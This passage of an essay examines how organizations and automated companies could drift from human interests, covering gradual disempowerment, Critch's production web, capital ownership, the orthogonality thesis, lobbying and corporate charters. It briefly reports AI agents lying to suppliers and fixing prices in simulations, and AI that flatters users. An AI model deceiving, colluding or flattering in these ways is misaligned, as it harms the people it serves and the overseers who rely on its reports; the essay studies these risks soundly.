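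Courts can make an organization pay for harm, as they eventually did with DuPont. Lawsuits can work against a company with no employees, so this check may outlast strikes. AI might strengthen it by making legal help cheaper for victims. But courts depend on the state to enforce their judgments, and the state's reasons for serving people could change.

Rivals can take customers from a company that overcharges or wastes money, even if those rivals have no human staff. But competition also put the considerate factory on the river out of business, and it gives companies a strong reason to replace their employees with AI.

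Finally, organizations are slow, and Robert Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments can control companies. A legislature that takes two years to close a loophole can keep up with a company that finds a new loophole every five years, but not with a company that finds one every week.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI ever tried to seize power. They call this loss of influence, as AI replaces the human work on which institutions depend, gradual disempowerment. Their argument has six steps:

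1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and they supply labor and thought that the institutions cannot do without.
3. If institutions need less human labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
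5. Drift in one institution spreads to others. A company can spend its profits on lobbying, for instance, and the new laws may increase its profits.
6. If the institutions drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens. In the extreme case, they cannot even feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Someone who wants a coffee can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and he can pay because he, too, does work that somebody values. Nobody in the chain has to care about him. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this protection because they have never seen an economy without it.

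Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking, which would leave them fewer other jobs to move to. Employers would also save money, because they can copy software instead of training each worker, and minimum wages and payroll taxes don't apply to it. The expectation of automation could also speed it up. If students stop training for a profession because they think AI will soon take it over, employers will run short of people and turn to AI earlier.

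States depend on people for obedience as well as taxes. On the night of November 9, 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German officer at a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate to a growing crowd after failing to get clear instructions from his superiors. An automated border post would have had no officer to make that decision, although its software might have had better instructions. Governments also have a reason to avoid mistreating the groups from which they recruit soldiers and police, but that reason would disappear if machines did those jobs.

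The argument about culture (people's beliefs, values and art) is less familiar. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but they have always needed living people to hold them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. AI systems could keep spreading an idea no matter what it did to the people who believed it.

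Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to correct another would only shift the burden between them. If people lost their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state's payments while the state depended less on their taxes, so it would gain power over them.

This shows only that checks and balances could fail. Institutions that start out fairly well aligned can also correct one that drifts, as when voters demand regulation of a harmful industry. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. Many governments still restricted smoking eventually. They acted slowly, but they had time, and the public health officials and voters who pressed for the change still had influence.

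The outcome could also be milder than the sixth step suggests. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are rich but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have flourishing art but little influence over the states around them.

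### States that live on oil

Some governments already need their people's work less than others do. A government that earns most of its money from oil can pay its soldiers and reward its main supporters without taxing everyone else. Political scientists call such countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how a state can become less accountable when it depends less on its citizens.

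*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, makes the same comparison but exaggerates the result. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on public services and jobs for citizens. These two countries fit relative disempowerment better, since their citizens live fairly comfortably but have little power to remove their rulers.

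Norway is a harder case for the theory because it was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that a country can keep its government accountable if it has strong institutions before the money arrives, which is the best argument for acting early on AI. But Norway also kept taxing wages, and its people's work still matters to the rest of its economy. Even the least accountable oil state has human soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, so comparing AI to oil probably understates how independent of its people a fully automated state could become.

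### Companies without people

Three other writers describe where this process could lead. In Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The batteries help a mother drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, each time for good business reasons. An automated fund buys the shares. By the end, production is growing but no longer serves anyone, because the company sells its batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

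Alexander uses two companies to show how such an economy could sustain itself. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. They could keep trading even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. He doubts that anyone would build such a loop on purpose, because companies begin by selling to people or to other companies that sell to people, and people remain the "stockholders of last resort." But small errors could compound. If each of 100 companies in a chain served 99% of what the one before it wanted, the last would serve only 37% of the original purpose.

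Alexander also explains why laws might fail. An automated ride-hailing service could run on computers whose owners it paid in digital currency, so police would have no office to raid or executive to arrest. A company told to make money while obeying Brazilian law would have good reason to look for loopholes, and a clever enough company would find them. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

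*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how companies could escape human control without an accident. In its scenario, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions. Those that automate most do best, so the rest follow. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing then begin to supply one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. For years people get excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realize that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

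Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, and countries with strict rules relax them to attract business. He calls the process in these stories a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since it will still get there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

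This explains why repairing one company would not help, which Alexander's story does not. Critch thinks people would need both AI systems with strong preferences against pushing humans aside and ways to reduce competitive pressure, much as one law could bind all five factories on the river. His story is less convincing about why the companies never change course. An automated chief executive that served its board faithfully should warn the directors that they were heading for disaster. The directors might have stopped holding such discussions because rivals that skipped them decided faster, but this would have to happen at nearly every company, and governments would have to fail as well.

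In *Feeding the Beast* (2021), Dominic Leggett claims that the dangerous machine already exists. He treats the whole system of corporate markets as a computer that seeks the highest return on capital, and gives three reasons why the system pursues nothing else. Limited liability means that investors can lose only what they put in, so most of them care only about returns. The law makes managers put shareholders first. Competition gives the most ruthless companies more capital, which they use to expand. He concludes that the system values human welfare and life only where it needs them to produce a return.

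The second reason is weak because courts leave directors a lot of freedom. The first also goes too far, since some shareholders vote for environmental and social aims. A market isn't an organization either, because its members don't coordinate for a common purpose. Leggett's exception is the most useful part of his argument. If companies protect people only where profit requires it, that protection will last only as long as profit requires it. Kulveit and colleagues ask how long that will be.

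### Would people still own the companies?

People who lost their wages to AI could still have an income. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that people would still own the factories, computers and shares. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. AI advisers could also invest on people's behalf, so the owners would not have to understand the new economy themselves.

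Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that ownership would protect people for long. He compares them to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who started with most of the capital and control of the political system but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries peacefully. They owned land, while the new wealth came from factories and railways. They could not easily buy a share of every new business, because many founders started with a small loan and expanded out of profits. Investors have the same difficulty today with young private companies.

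Millidge also argues that owners cannot capture all the value that others create, and that even small losses add up. Suppose people start out owning the whole economy, and 1% of their share passes to AI systems in each round of investment. After *n* rounds they own 0.99ⁿ of it, which is about half after 69 rounds. If the economy grows by 10% a round, it will by then be about 720 times its original size, and people's half will be worth about 360 times what they started with.

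They would be immensely rich by today's standards, and Millidge himself expects living standards to rise for a long time. But some things, such as land, are in fixed supply. If the price of land rose as fast as the economy, people could afford only half as much of it as before. A fall in people's share of wealth can therefore leave them with less of anything in fixed supply, even if they are richer overall.

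The calculation assumes that AI systems can keep what they earn and that none of it returns to people. If taxes returned 4% of the AI systems' share to people in each round, people's share, *h*, would settle where their losses equal their gains, or where 0.01*h* = 0.04(1 − *h*). That gives *h* = 0.8, so people would keep 80% of the economy indefinitely. The aristocrats are also an imperfect comparison, because the industrialists who overtook them were people with full property rights. Lawmakers have yet to decide whether AI systems or AI-run firms can own property.

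However, taxes and property rights both depend on the state, which brings back the worry about oil revenue. They would also matter more than they do now, because someone who loses her savings today can still earn a living, but someone who lived entirely on dividends would have no other income if she lost them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, answers that the remedy is political, since people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true of their legal rights, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether a government would still respond to voters when it no longer needed them for anything else.

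Millidge's last objection is that owners have much less control than managers, and would have even less if the managers were AI systems that thought faster and knew more. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that there is no massive gap between what shareholders want and what companies do, although many shareholders know little about the companies they own. Companies have mostly served such shareholders well, but their managers have been humans whom shareholders could sue and boards could dismiss.

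Ownership also protects only owners. Davidson expects economic power to become much more concentrated, since relatively few people own significant capital. He suggests that governments could tax AI and use the money to give everyone an investment, letting them spend only the income from it. People would then not depend on a new government decision every year. Without something like this, most people might lose their influence even if humans as a group kept all of theirs.

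### Would obedient AI be enough?

Davidson thinks this concentration of power is much more likely than everyone losing power. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, he argues, the few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies could ask them what would happen next. If these people learned that they were about to lose control, they would have every reason to stop it, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite obedient AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

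One commenter on Davidson's post suggested that AI systems may serve an institution instead of the people who nominally run it. Britain's tax office, for example, collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament fought a civil war with Charles I and had him beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered his fate. The example shows that people can keep formal power after losing real power, but it is poor evidence that they don't notice the loss.

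Leaders might notice and still feel unable to stop. Suppose two companies each improve their revenue by 1% with every major decision. One lets its AI system make 50 such decisions a year, while the other has people review them and makes only ten. The first grows by 64% and the second by 10%. But if the first also makes one mistake that cuts its revenue by 40%, and the second company's reviewers prevent the same mistake, the second comes out ahead. Human oversight can therefore be a competitive advantage, but it becomes a disadvantage when people no longer catch serious mistakes that the AI misses, or when the mistakes hurt only outsiders.

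Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In this argument, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies stop selling AI that tells the truth. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it less worrying than AI that seeks power.

Some evidence supports the first part of that story. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs or make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they rated those with a moderate or severe risk more favorably than average. Such conversations also seemed to become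 more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though it is unclear why.

The study measured the potential for harm, and its data usually did not show what users did afterwards. It also covers individual conversations, not the control of companies or states. Still, it suggests that Davidson cannot simply assume people will choose truthful advisers. Presidents and chief executives have stronger reasons than most users to want the truth, though many have surrounded themselves with flatterers.

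Davidson also argues that letting capable, well-aligned AI make decisions could be good for people, because human decision-makers are often selfish and mistaken. A gradual process would also give people time to understand it and respond with AI's help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegating work to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the AI, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Evidence for one step in the process is not evidence for the rest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption.

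These are good reasons not to treat the six steps as a forecast. Early action is still needed, though, because an arrangement can become irreversible before anyone wants to reverse it. A hospital that replaces its nurses with robots can hire them back the next year, but after twenty years it may find that nobody has trained as a nurse.

### Would machine-run companies keep to the rules?

*I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay on the website Edge, agrees with most of what Leggett says about companies but reaches the opposite, optimistic conclusion. It describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but also a great deal of good, because they compete to provide useful products and mostly obey the law. It argues that the first superintelligent machines would be expensive to run, so they would have to earn money by serving customers better than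 human companies can. People would then enjoy cheaper goods and more leisure.

This argument repeats the case for profit and depends on much the same conditions. Customers need money to spend, and machine-run companies must gain more by following the rules than by breaking them. The AI agents that lied to suppliers in simulated vending businesses give us reason to doubt that such companies would follow the rules unprompted. The essay itself says that the machines would be motivated to serve people "at least for a while." Critch's production web also begins with years of cheap and excellent goods, so we could not tell from a good start whether events were following the essay's scenario or Critch's.

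The essay presents governments as a greater concern than companies, since they make their own laws and compete through taxation and war. This makes sense, because a court or regulator may restrain a company that mistreats people, but perhaps only other governments could restrain a government that no longer needs its people.

### What the figures on human work show

The economy still depends heavily on people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labor's share of US output has been around 60% for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A narrower measure of labor's share has fallen since its peak around 1970. Employees' pay and benefits now make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from producing the country's output.

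The 60% figure includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed, while the narrower measure covers only employees, so the ten-point gap between them doesn't show how much labor has lost. The decline began decades before companies had AI that could replace many workers, so much of it must have other causes. Two possible causes are weaker competition and weaker unions, since either can raise profits at workers' expense.

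We could measure labor's share perfectly and still not know how much organizations need people. A power company might spend only 5% of its revenue on staff and be unable to supply power without them, while a law firm might spend 60% on staff whom software could replace next year. A steady share would not be reassuring either, because the figures could look healthy until quite late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

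Kulveit and colleagues would rather track AI's share of output and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make with little human involvement. Strikes offer a more direct test. If a company's staff walked out for a month and output barely fell, the company no longer needed them, however much it was still paying them.

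## Would greater intelligence make an organization friendlier?

An organization that no longer needed people might still treat them well if it understood what it was doing to them. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that companies lack this understanding. His essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and might destroy civilization to turn the planet into strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a machine could outthink everyone but never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realized that corporations are already machines of this kind.

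### Do companies lack insight?

Psychologists use the word "insight" for the ability to recognize one's own condition, such as knowing that one has a mental illness. Chiang accepts that the people who run companies probably have this ability. But he says capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and leads them to replace their own idea of what is good with "whatever the market decides." He concludes that Silicon Valley's fear of AI is really a fear of unchecked capitalism. He later said much the same about most fears of technology, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. He wants companies to recognize the consequences of what they do.

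In his reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander agrees that a company and an AI might both pursue a goal relentlessly and ignore most of what people value, but he doesn't think the cause is a lack of insight. Everyone who makes up Facebook knows that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander expects a superintelligent AI to be in much the same position.

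Alexander also objects that a likeness between companies and AI doesn't show that AI is safe. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real power plants and that engineers will never build any others. The psychology of billionaires can't explain the fear of AI either, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley took it up. Several commenters thought Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and only using AI to illustrate it. That is true of most of the essay. But Chiang also says that the doomsayers' fears, though genuine, needn't reflect a real threat, and Alexander's objection to that claim is sound.

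Greater insight can lead a company to stop doing harm that damages its own interests, but a company that profits from harm also needs a reason to stop. Wells Fargo's sales goals cost its shareholders billions of dollars, so a bank with more insight would have dropped them for its own sake. At DuPont, the medical and legal departments already wanted to stop using C8, but executives kept using it because they reasonably expected it to be profitable.

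Chiang wrote that Google, Facebook and Amazon avoid antitrust scrutiny because they don't raise prices for consumers. In *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong*, the economist Joshua Gans replied that they attract a great deal of scrutiny, which makes them hold back from using their full market power. The European Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion six months before Chiang's essay appeared, though its investigation took almost seven years.

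Chiang also asked why Facebook didn't sell a version without ads, and concluded that showing people ads was its real goal. Gans thought it more likely that ads earned the company more than users would pay to avoid them. Later events support Gans, because Facebook's parent company began selling ad-free subscriptions in Europe in 2023 under pressure from privacy regulators. It was evidently willing to give up the ads when the rules changed.

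Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, makes a similar comparison in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), but he uses the history of companies to predict how AI will behave. He calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs." AI researchers often discuss the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that would turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips. Stross says real companies are less single-minded. A carmaker, for example, wants to make cars, earn revenue, expand into new areas and please whoever is currently in charge.

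### Does intelligence change an organization's goals?

Alexander's remark about Facebook is an informal version of the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the thesis by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. More of this skill gives an agent better ways to reach its goal but no reason to replace that goal. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what he will suffer on any future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Monday. Even if this preference is irrational, he might still be brilliant at planning his life around it.

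The thesis seems easy to apply to organizations because their goals come largely from charters, owners and rewards. An analyst who leaves a tobacco company for a cancer charity uses the same intelligence for nearly the opposite purpose.

A different definition would give a different answer. In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, Benthall prefers the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea of rationality, which aims at consensus through principled discussion. An organization that became more rational in this sense would have to listen to the people it affected, so it would probably become friendlier. But this definition already includes much of the friendliness. A company could get far better at forecasting and planning without getting any better at listening to the people it affects.

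A more practical objection is that organizations get their goals from their members' morals as well as from charters and rewards. This resembles Bostrom's suggestion that we could predict the goals of some artificial minds by inheritance. A digital copy of a person's brain, for instance, might keep that person's motives even after becoming superintelligent. He warns that copying or enhancing a mind could corrupt the motives it inherited, and organizations run a similar risk when they promote people only for results.

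Members' morals are fairly hard to remove. One of Benthall's readers said that organizations would work much better if they could brainwash employees into valuing nothing but the organization. Benthall replied that they already try, using bonuses and stock options or, for states, national identity. The reader answered that the number of methods shows how poorly each one works. This is encouraging as long as people do the work, but a company could train AI staff to share its goals from the start.

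Organizations also tend to have less stable goals than the machines Bostrom has in mind. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) says that Bostrom's replies to critics rely on the possibility of an AI with stable final goals that override everything else. A firm that is a coalition of managers, workers and investors rarely has such goals. As its members become more intelligent, they might persuade each other to adopt better goals for the firm, but a faction might equally use its intelligence to take over. How likely an organization is to be both brilliant and callous depends on who controls its goals and what they gain by changing them.

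Bostrom describes one situation in which an intelligent agent would choose to become more trustworthy. Normally it has reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But if others won't deal with an agent they don't trust, it may gain by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting them verify the change. This is the best reason to think that intelligence could improve an organization's goals and not just its outward behavior. However, it requires partners who can see inside the organization. It also protects only people whose trust the organization needs, so it may not protect a town downstream from a factory if the town has nothing to offer in return for a promise.

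### Foresight and concealment

An organization can behave well without having good goals if it expects to lose more than it gains by behaving badly. Intelligence affects this calculation in several ways. Suppose a company can make $50 million by cheating its suppliers, but they will stop dealing with it if they find out. The table shows what the company would do if it cared only about money.

| The company | Yearly profit at risk | Years it looks ahead | Chance of discovery | Expected loss | Choice |
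|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | $10 million | 3 | 100% | $30 million | Cheat |
| Far-sighted | $10 million | 10 | 100% | $100 million | Deal honestly |
| Far-sighted and good at hiding | $10 million | 10 | 40% | $40 million | Cheat |
| Far-sighted, with little need of suppliers | $2 million | 10 | 100% | $20 million | Cheat |

The company becomes honest when it becomes more far-sighted, but it cheats again when it gets better at concealment or depends less on others, even though its goal stays the same. Bostrom makes the same point about an AI that cooperates with people only because cooperation helps it calculate more decimals of pi. If it found that it could calculate more by destroying humanity, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn." We could therefore learn little from decades of good conduct about what such an organization would do in a new situation.

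Foresight and skill at concealment would have had opposite effects at DuPont too. Executives who foresaw how much the pollution would eventually cost the company would have had reason to build the incinerator, unless they were also clever enough to keep the pollution hidden.

Greater intelligence can also reduce the cost of preventing harm. A factory on the river that gave the town's losses a weight of 0.1 would pay at most $1 million to prevent them, so it would keep dumping if treating the waste cost more than that. If its engineers found a way to treat the waste for $500,000, it would stop. The same invention would make no difference to a company that gave the town no weight and expected no fine. So greater intelligence may help most when an organization already cares a little about the people it affects.

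The people who look for wrongdoing can become more intelligent too. *Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that fraud persists despite strict rules because, within a firm, the strength of detection comes to match the severity of fraud in a "cat-and-mouse" balance. If this is right, more skillful fraud should lead to more skillful detection, and neither would gain a lasting advantage. But this would offer little protection if one company became much more intelligent than everyone who might investigate it. A participant in the discussion of Benthall's post proposed better systems for tracking companies' reputations, which would help make honesty profitable as long as the companies didn't run those systems.

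### Survival, growth and lobbying

Bostrom lists means that almost any agent would find useful, including self-preservation, better technology and more resources. A company needs money for most of these. Stross compares revenue to breathing, because a company that doesn't earn enough goes bust or gets bought by a rival, whatever it was trying to achieve. He notes that a typical company on the S&P 500 index of large American firms lasted 60 years in the 1950s but now lasts less than 20.

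A company might not need to grow forever to survive, but the stock market gives it a reason to try. A share is a claim on future earnings, so investors pay far less for it when the company stops growing (Salon, 2026). Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and investors want a 10% return. If they expect payments to grow by 6% a year forever, the share is worth 5/(0.10 − 0.06), or $125. If they expect no growth, it is worth 5/0.10, or $50. Managers paid in shares would lose 60% of that wealth, even though the company was just as profitable as before.

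A modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent this drive to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check the count, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about. Similarly, a museum that wants only to stay open can always use a larger reserve fund. Still, instrumental convergence is only a tendency. Atlantic Philanthropies, a large American foundation, gave away all its money and closed in 2020 because its founder wanted it to.

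Lobbying is another means that suits many goals. Intuit, for example, makes the tax software TurboTax and would lose business if Americans could file their taxes online with the government for free. In 2002 Intuit and other software companies agreed to offer free filing to most taxpayers, and in return the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) promised not to build its own free service. Justin Elliott and Paul Kiel reported in *Inside TurboTax's 20-Year Fight to Stop Americans From Filing Their Taxes for Free* (2019) that Intuit had lobbied for years to keep the government from offering such a service, while steering people who qualified for free filing towards paid products. The IRS dropped its promise that year. In 2022 Intuit agreed to pay $141 million to settle the states' claims that it had misled customers, without admitting wrongdoing.

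This could happen without anyone at Intuit disliking taxpayers. A company with a kinder purpose might also have lobbied to survive, but it would have had more reason to give way once a free service could do the job better.

Lobbying may also help companies hide fraud. In *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu studied large American frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. Firms that lobbied evaded detection for 117 days longer than firms that did not, and regulators were 38% less likely to catch them. Fraudulent firms also spent 29% more on lobbying during their frauds than at other times. *Former Members of the U.S. Congress and Fraud Enforcement* found that companies with former members of Congress on their boards also kept their frauds hidden longer, and paid lower penalties when caught.

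These results don't prove that political influence protects fraud, because firms that lobby may differ in other ways. Larger firms, for example, may lobby more and have more complicated accounts. The studies also leave out frauds that nobody discovered, so they may miss the firms that were best at hiding. Lobbying evidently doesn't keep a company from being investigated. According to *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, about half of investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involve firms that lobby, more than double the rate of lobbying among firms in general.

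Regulators can also win. Stross points out that cars lacked standard seat belts in the 1950s and crumple zones in the 1970s, and he credits regulation for the improvement. But carmakers took decades to change their products, which gave legislators time. A European rule that websites must tell visitors about tracking cookies took effect in 2011, and Stross thinks it would have been useful in 1993 or 1996. He cites an estimate from Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, that the web went through five years' worth of change every year, which would make the rule 75 to 90 years late.

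### One superintelligent organization or many?

Even if intelligence doesn't make organizations friendly, rivalry between them might keep any one of them from doing whatever it likes. Benthall argued in the discussion of his post that a new superintelligence would have to compete with every existing organization. A participant added that the more political and military power you have, the harder it is to gain more, so even the United States and China can't dictate to the rest of the world.

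This argument fails if one organization can improve itself so quickly that rivals no longer matter. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) argues that this is unlikely. It uses Bostrom's formula for how fast a system's intelligence grows, *O*/*R*, where *O* is the effort that goes into improving the system and *R*, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how strongly the system resists improvement. If a more intelligent system puts in more effort while *R* stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. But *R* may rise, because the system will make the easy improvements first.

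For example, suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, and *O* is always a tenth of its current intelligence. If *R* stays at 1, the system's intelligence reaches about 148 after 50 years. If *R* always equals its current intelligence, the system's intelligence grows by only 0.1 a year and reaches 6 in the same time.

Benthall then asks what limits a system's ability to predict events. It can correct errors in its calculations until none remain, and it can find faster methods up to the limits of its hardware. It can't improve its starting assumptions by thought alone, because it needs evidence to tell which are better. To improve further, it needs more hardware and data, which it must get from the world. Benthall therefore expects many agents to compete for these resources, and he thinks that regulators of computing and data storage may matter more than the people who design algorithms.

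Benthall admits that the argument isn't decisive. A limit on improvement might be so far above present abilities that one system could far surpass everyone else before reaching it. The argument also applies best to a program working in isolation. A large company can buy hardware and collect data from millions of customers, and if better predictions attract more customers, it will collect still more data. Benthall's paper gives good reason to doubt that a program could take over the world by rewriting itself, but less reason to doubt that one organization could come to dominate.

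A dominant organization would also be dangerous if somebody else took control of it. Benthall warned in the original discussion that it would be ideal for a rogue AI to take over, since it would already have gathered the resources in one place. Another participant thought competition authorities might keep intelligent agents from merging, as they do with companies.

However, having many rival organizations is not necessarily safer. A commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that most steppe nomads were probably safe neighbors for a Chinese villager in the early eleventh century, but one dangerous nomad could be enough to harm the villager. Safety depends on whether the other organizations can stop the worst one. Suppose each organization has an independent 20% chance of having unfriendly goals. The table compares a world in which any single unfriendly organization can do terrible harm with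 one in which only a majority can. The last column assumes that competition raises each organization's chance of being unfriendly to 60%.

| What it takes to do terrible harm | One organization | Ten organizations at 20% | Ten organizations at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unfriendly organization | 20% | 89% | over 99% |
| An unfriendly majority | 20% | 0.6% | 63% |

Ten organizations are much safer than one if the others can contain a bad one, unless competition makes most of them worse. Competition may have that effect because restraint costs money, and each of the five factories on the river would lose its customers if it cleaned up alone. A single company that owned all five could afford to treat their waste, provided it cared about the town. Bostrom similarly notes that an agent without serious rivals, which he calls a singleton, would not need to develop weapons just to keep up in an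 arms race. But nobody could vote out, sue or outcompete a callous singleton.

One participant in Benthall's discussion imagined teams of digital copies of people competing for work. Copies need very little to live on, so they could undercut any human. A team could create thousands of copies for a job and delete all but one afterwards, or keep restarting a copy from a moment when it was particularly productive. Teams that refused to do this would lose work to the others. No team would rule the world, but the participant thought the result could be just as dangerous.

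Rivals might also cooperate against everyone else, as some AI agents did when they fixed prices. A law that bound all of them could protect people from both ruthless competition and collusion. But it would work only if some authority were strong enough to enforce it on the most capable organization, and that authority would be another powerful organization with its own goals.

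## Can an organization be built to keep humane goals?

An authority strong enough to restrain the most capable organization in the world would itself need humane goals, and would have to keep them once nobody could overrule it. In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, one participant in Benthall's discussion thought people should practise on existing organizations, including North Korea, Microsoft and the United Nations.

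Muehlhauser doubted that such practice would carry over to machines. He agreed that people could make progress on friendliness before anyone built a superintelligent AI, but he didn't think they could test their theories by making a corporation friendly. He suspected that even working out what friendliness requires would take a superintelligence. The participant traced the disagreement to the kind of AI each expected, and argued that if a successful AI turned out to be many competing agents rather than a single designed mind, it would be useful to know how to organize stupid or corrupt members into a group that is neither stupid nor corrupt.

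Today's teams of AI agents look much like his crowd, and those Shen and colleagues studied failed in familiar ways, by splitting up the work and ignoring objections. That strengthens the case for practice. Founders have tried for centuries to bind organizations to a purpose. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes when serving the public becomes costly.

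### Benefit corporations

The mildest way to build humane goals into a company is to change only its directors' duties. A Delaware public benefit corporation names a public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company materially affects.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Twitter. In 2022 its directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth, so refusing would have breached their duty. If Twitter had been a benefit corporation, its directors could have considered the sale's effect on the forum as well as the price.

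The law doesn't say how much weight each interest should get. In the river example, a board that gave each dollar of the town's losses a weight of 0.1 would dump and one that gave it 0.5 would not, but both could claim to have balanced the interests. The townspeople couldn't sue either board over this, because Delaware lets only stockholders enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also turn the company back into an ordinary corporation.

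Investors don't seem to mind the benefit corporation form. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that 295 benefit corporations raised more than $2.5 billion from venture capitalists and similar investors between 2013 and 2019. Perhaps investors accept the form because it constrains companies so little. Many states require benefit corporations to publish a regular report on the good they do, but when the law professor J. Haskell Murray checked a sample for *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), fewer than 10% had done so. These studies measure funding and reporting, so they don't show whether benefit corporations treat outsiders any better than their rivals do.

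### Foundations that own companies

A founder who wants a firmer safeguard can give the controlling shares to a foundation. Nobody can then buy the company against the foundation's wishes, which protects the company from the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales described. The arrangement is common in Denmark, where the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug company Novo Nordisk but has 77% of the votes.

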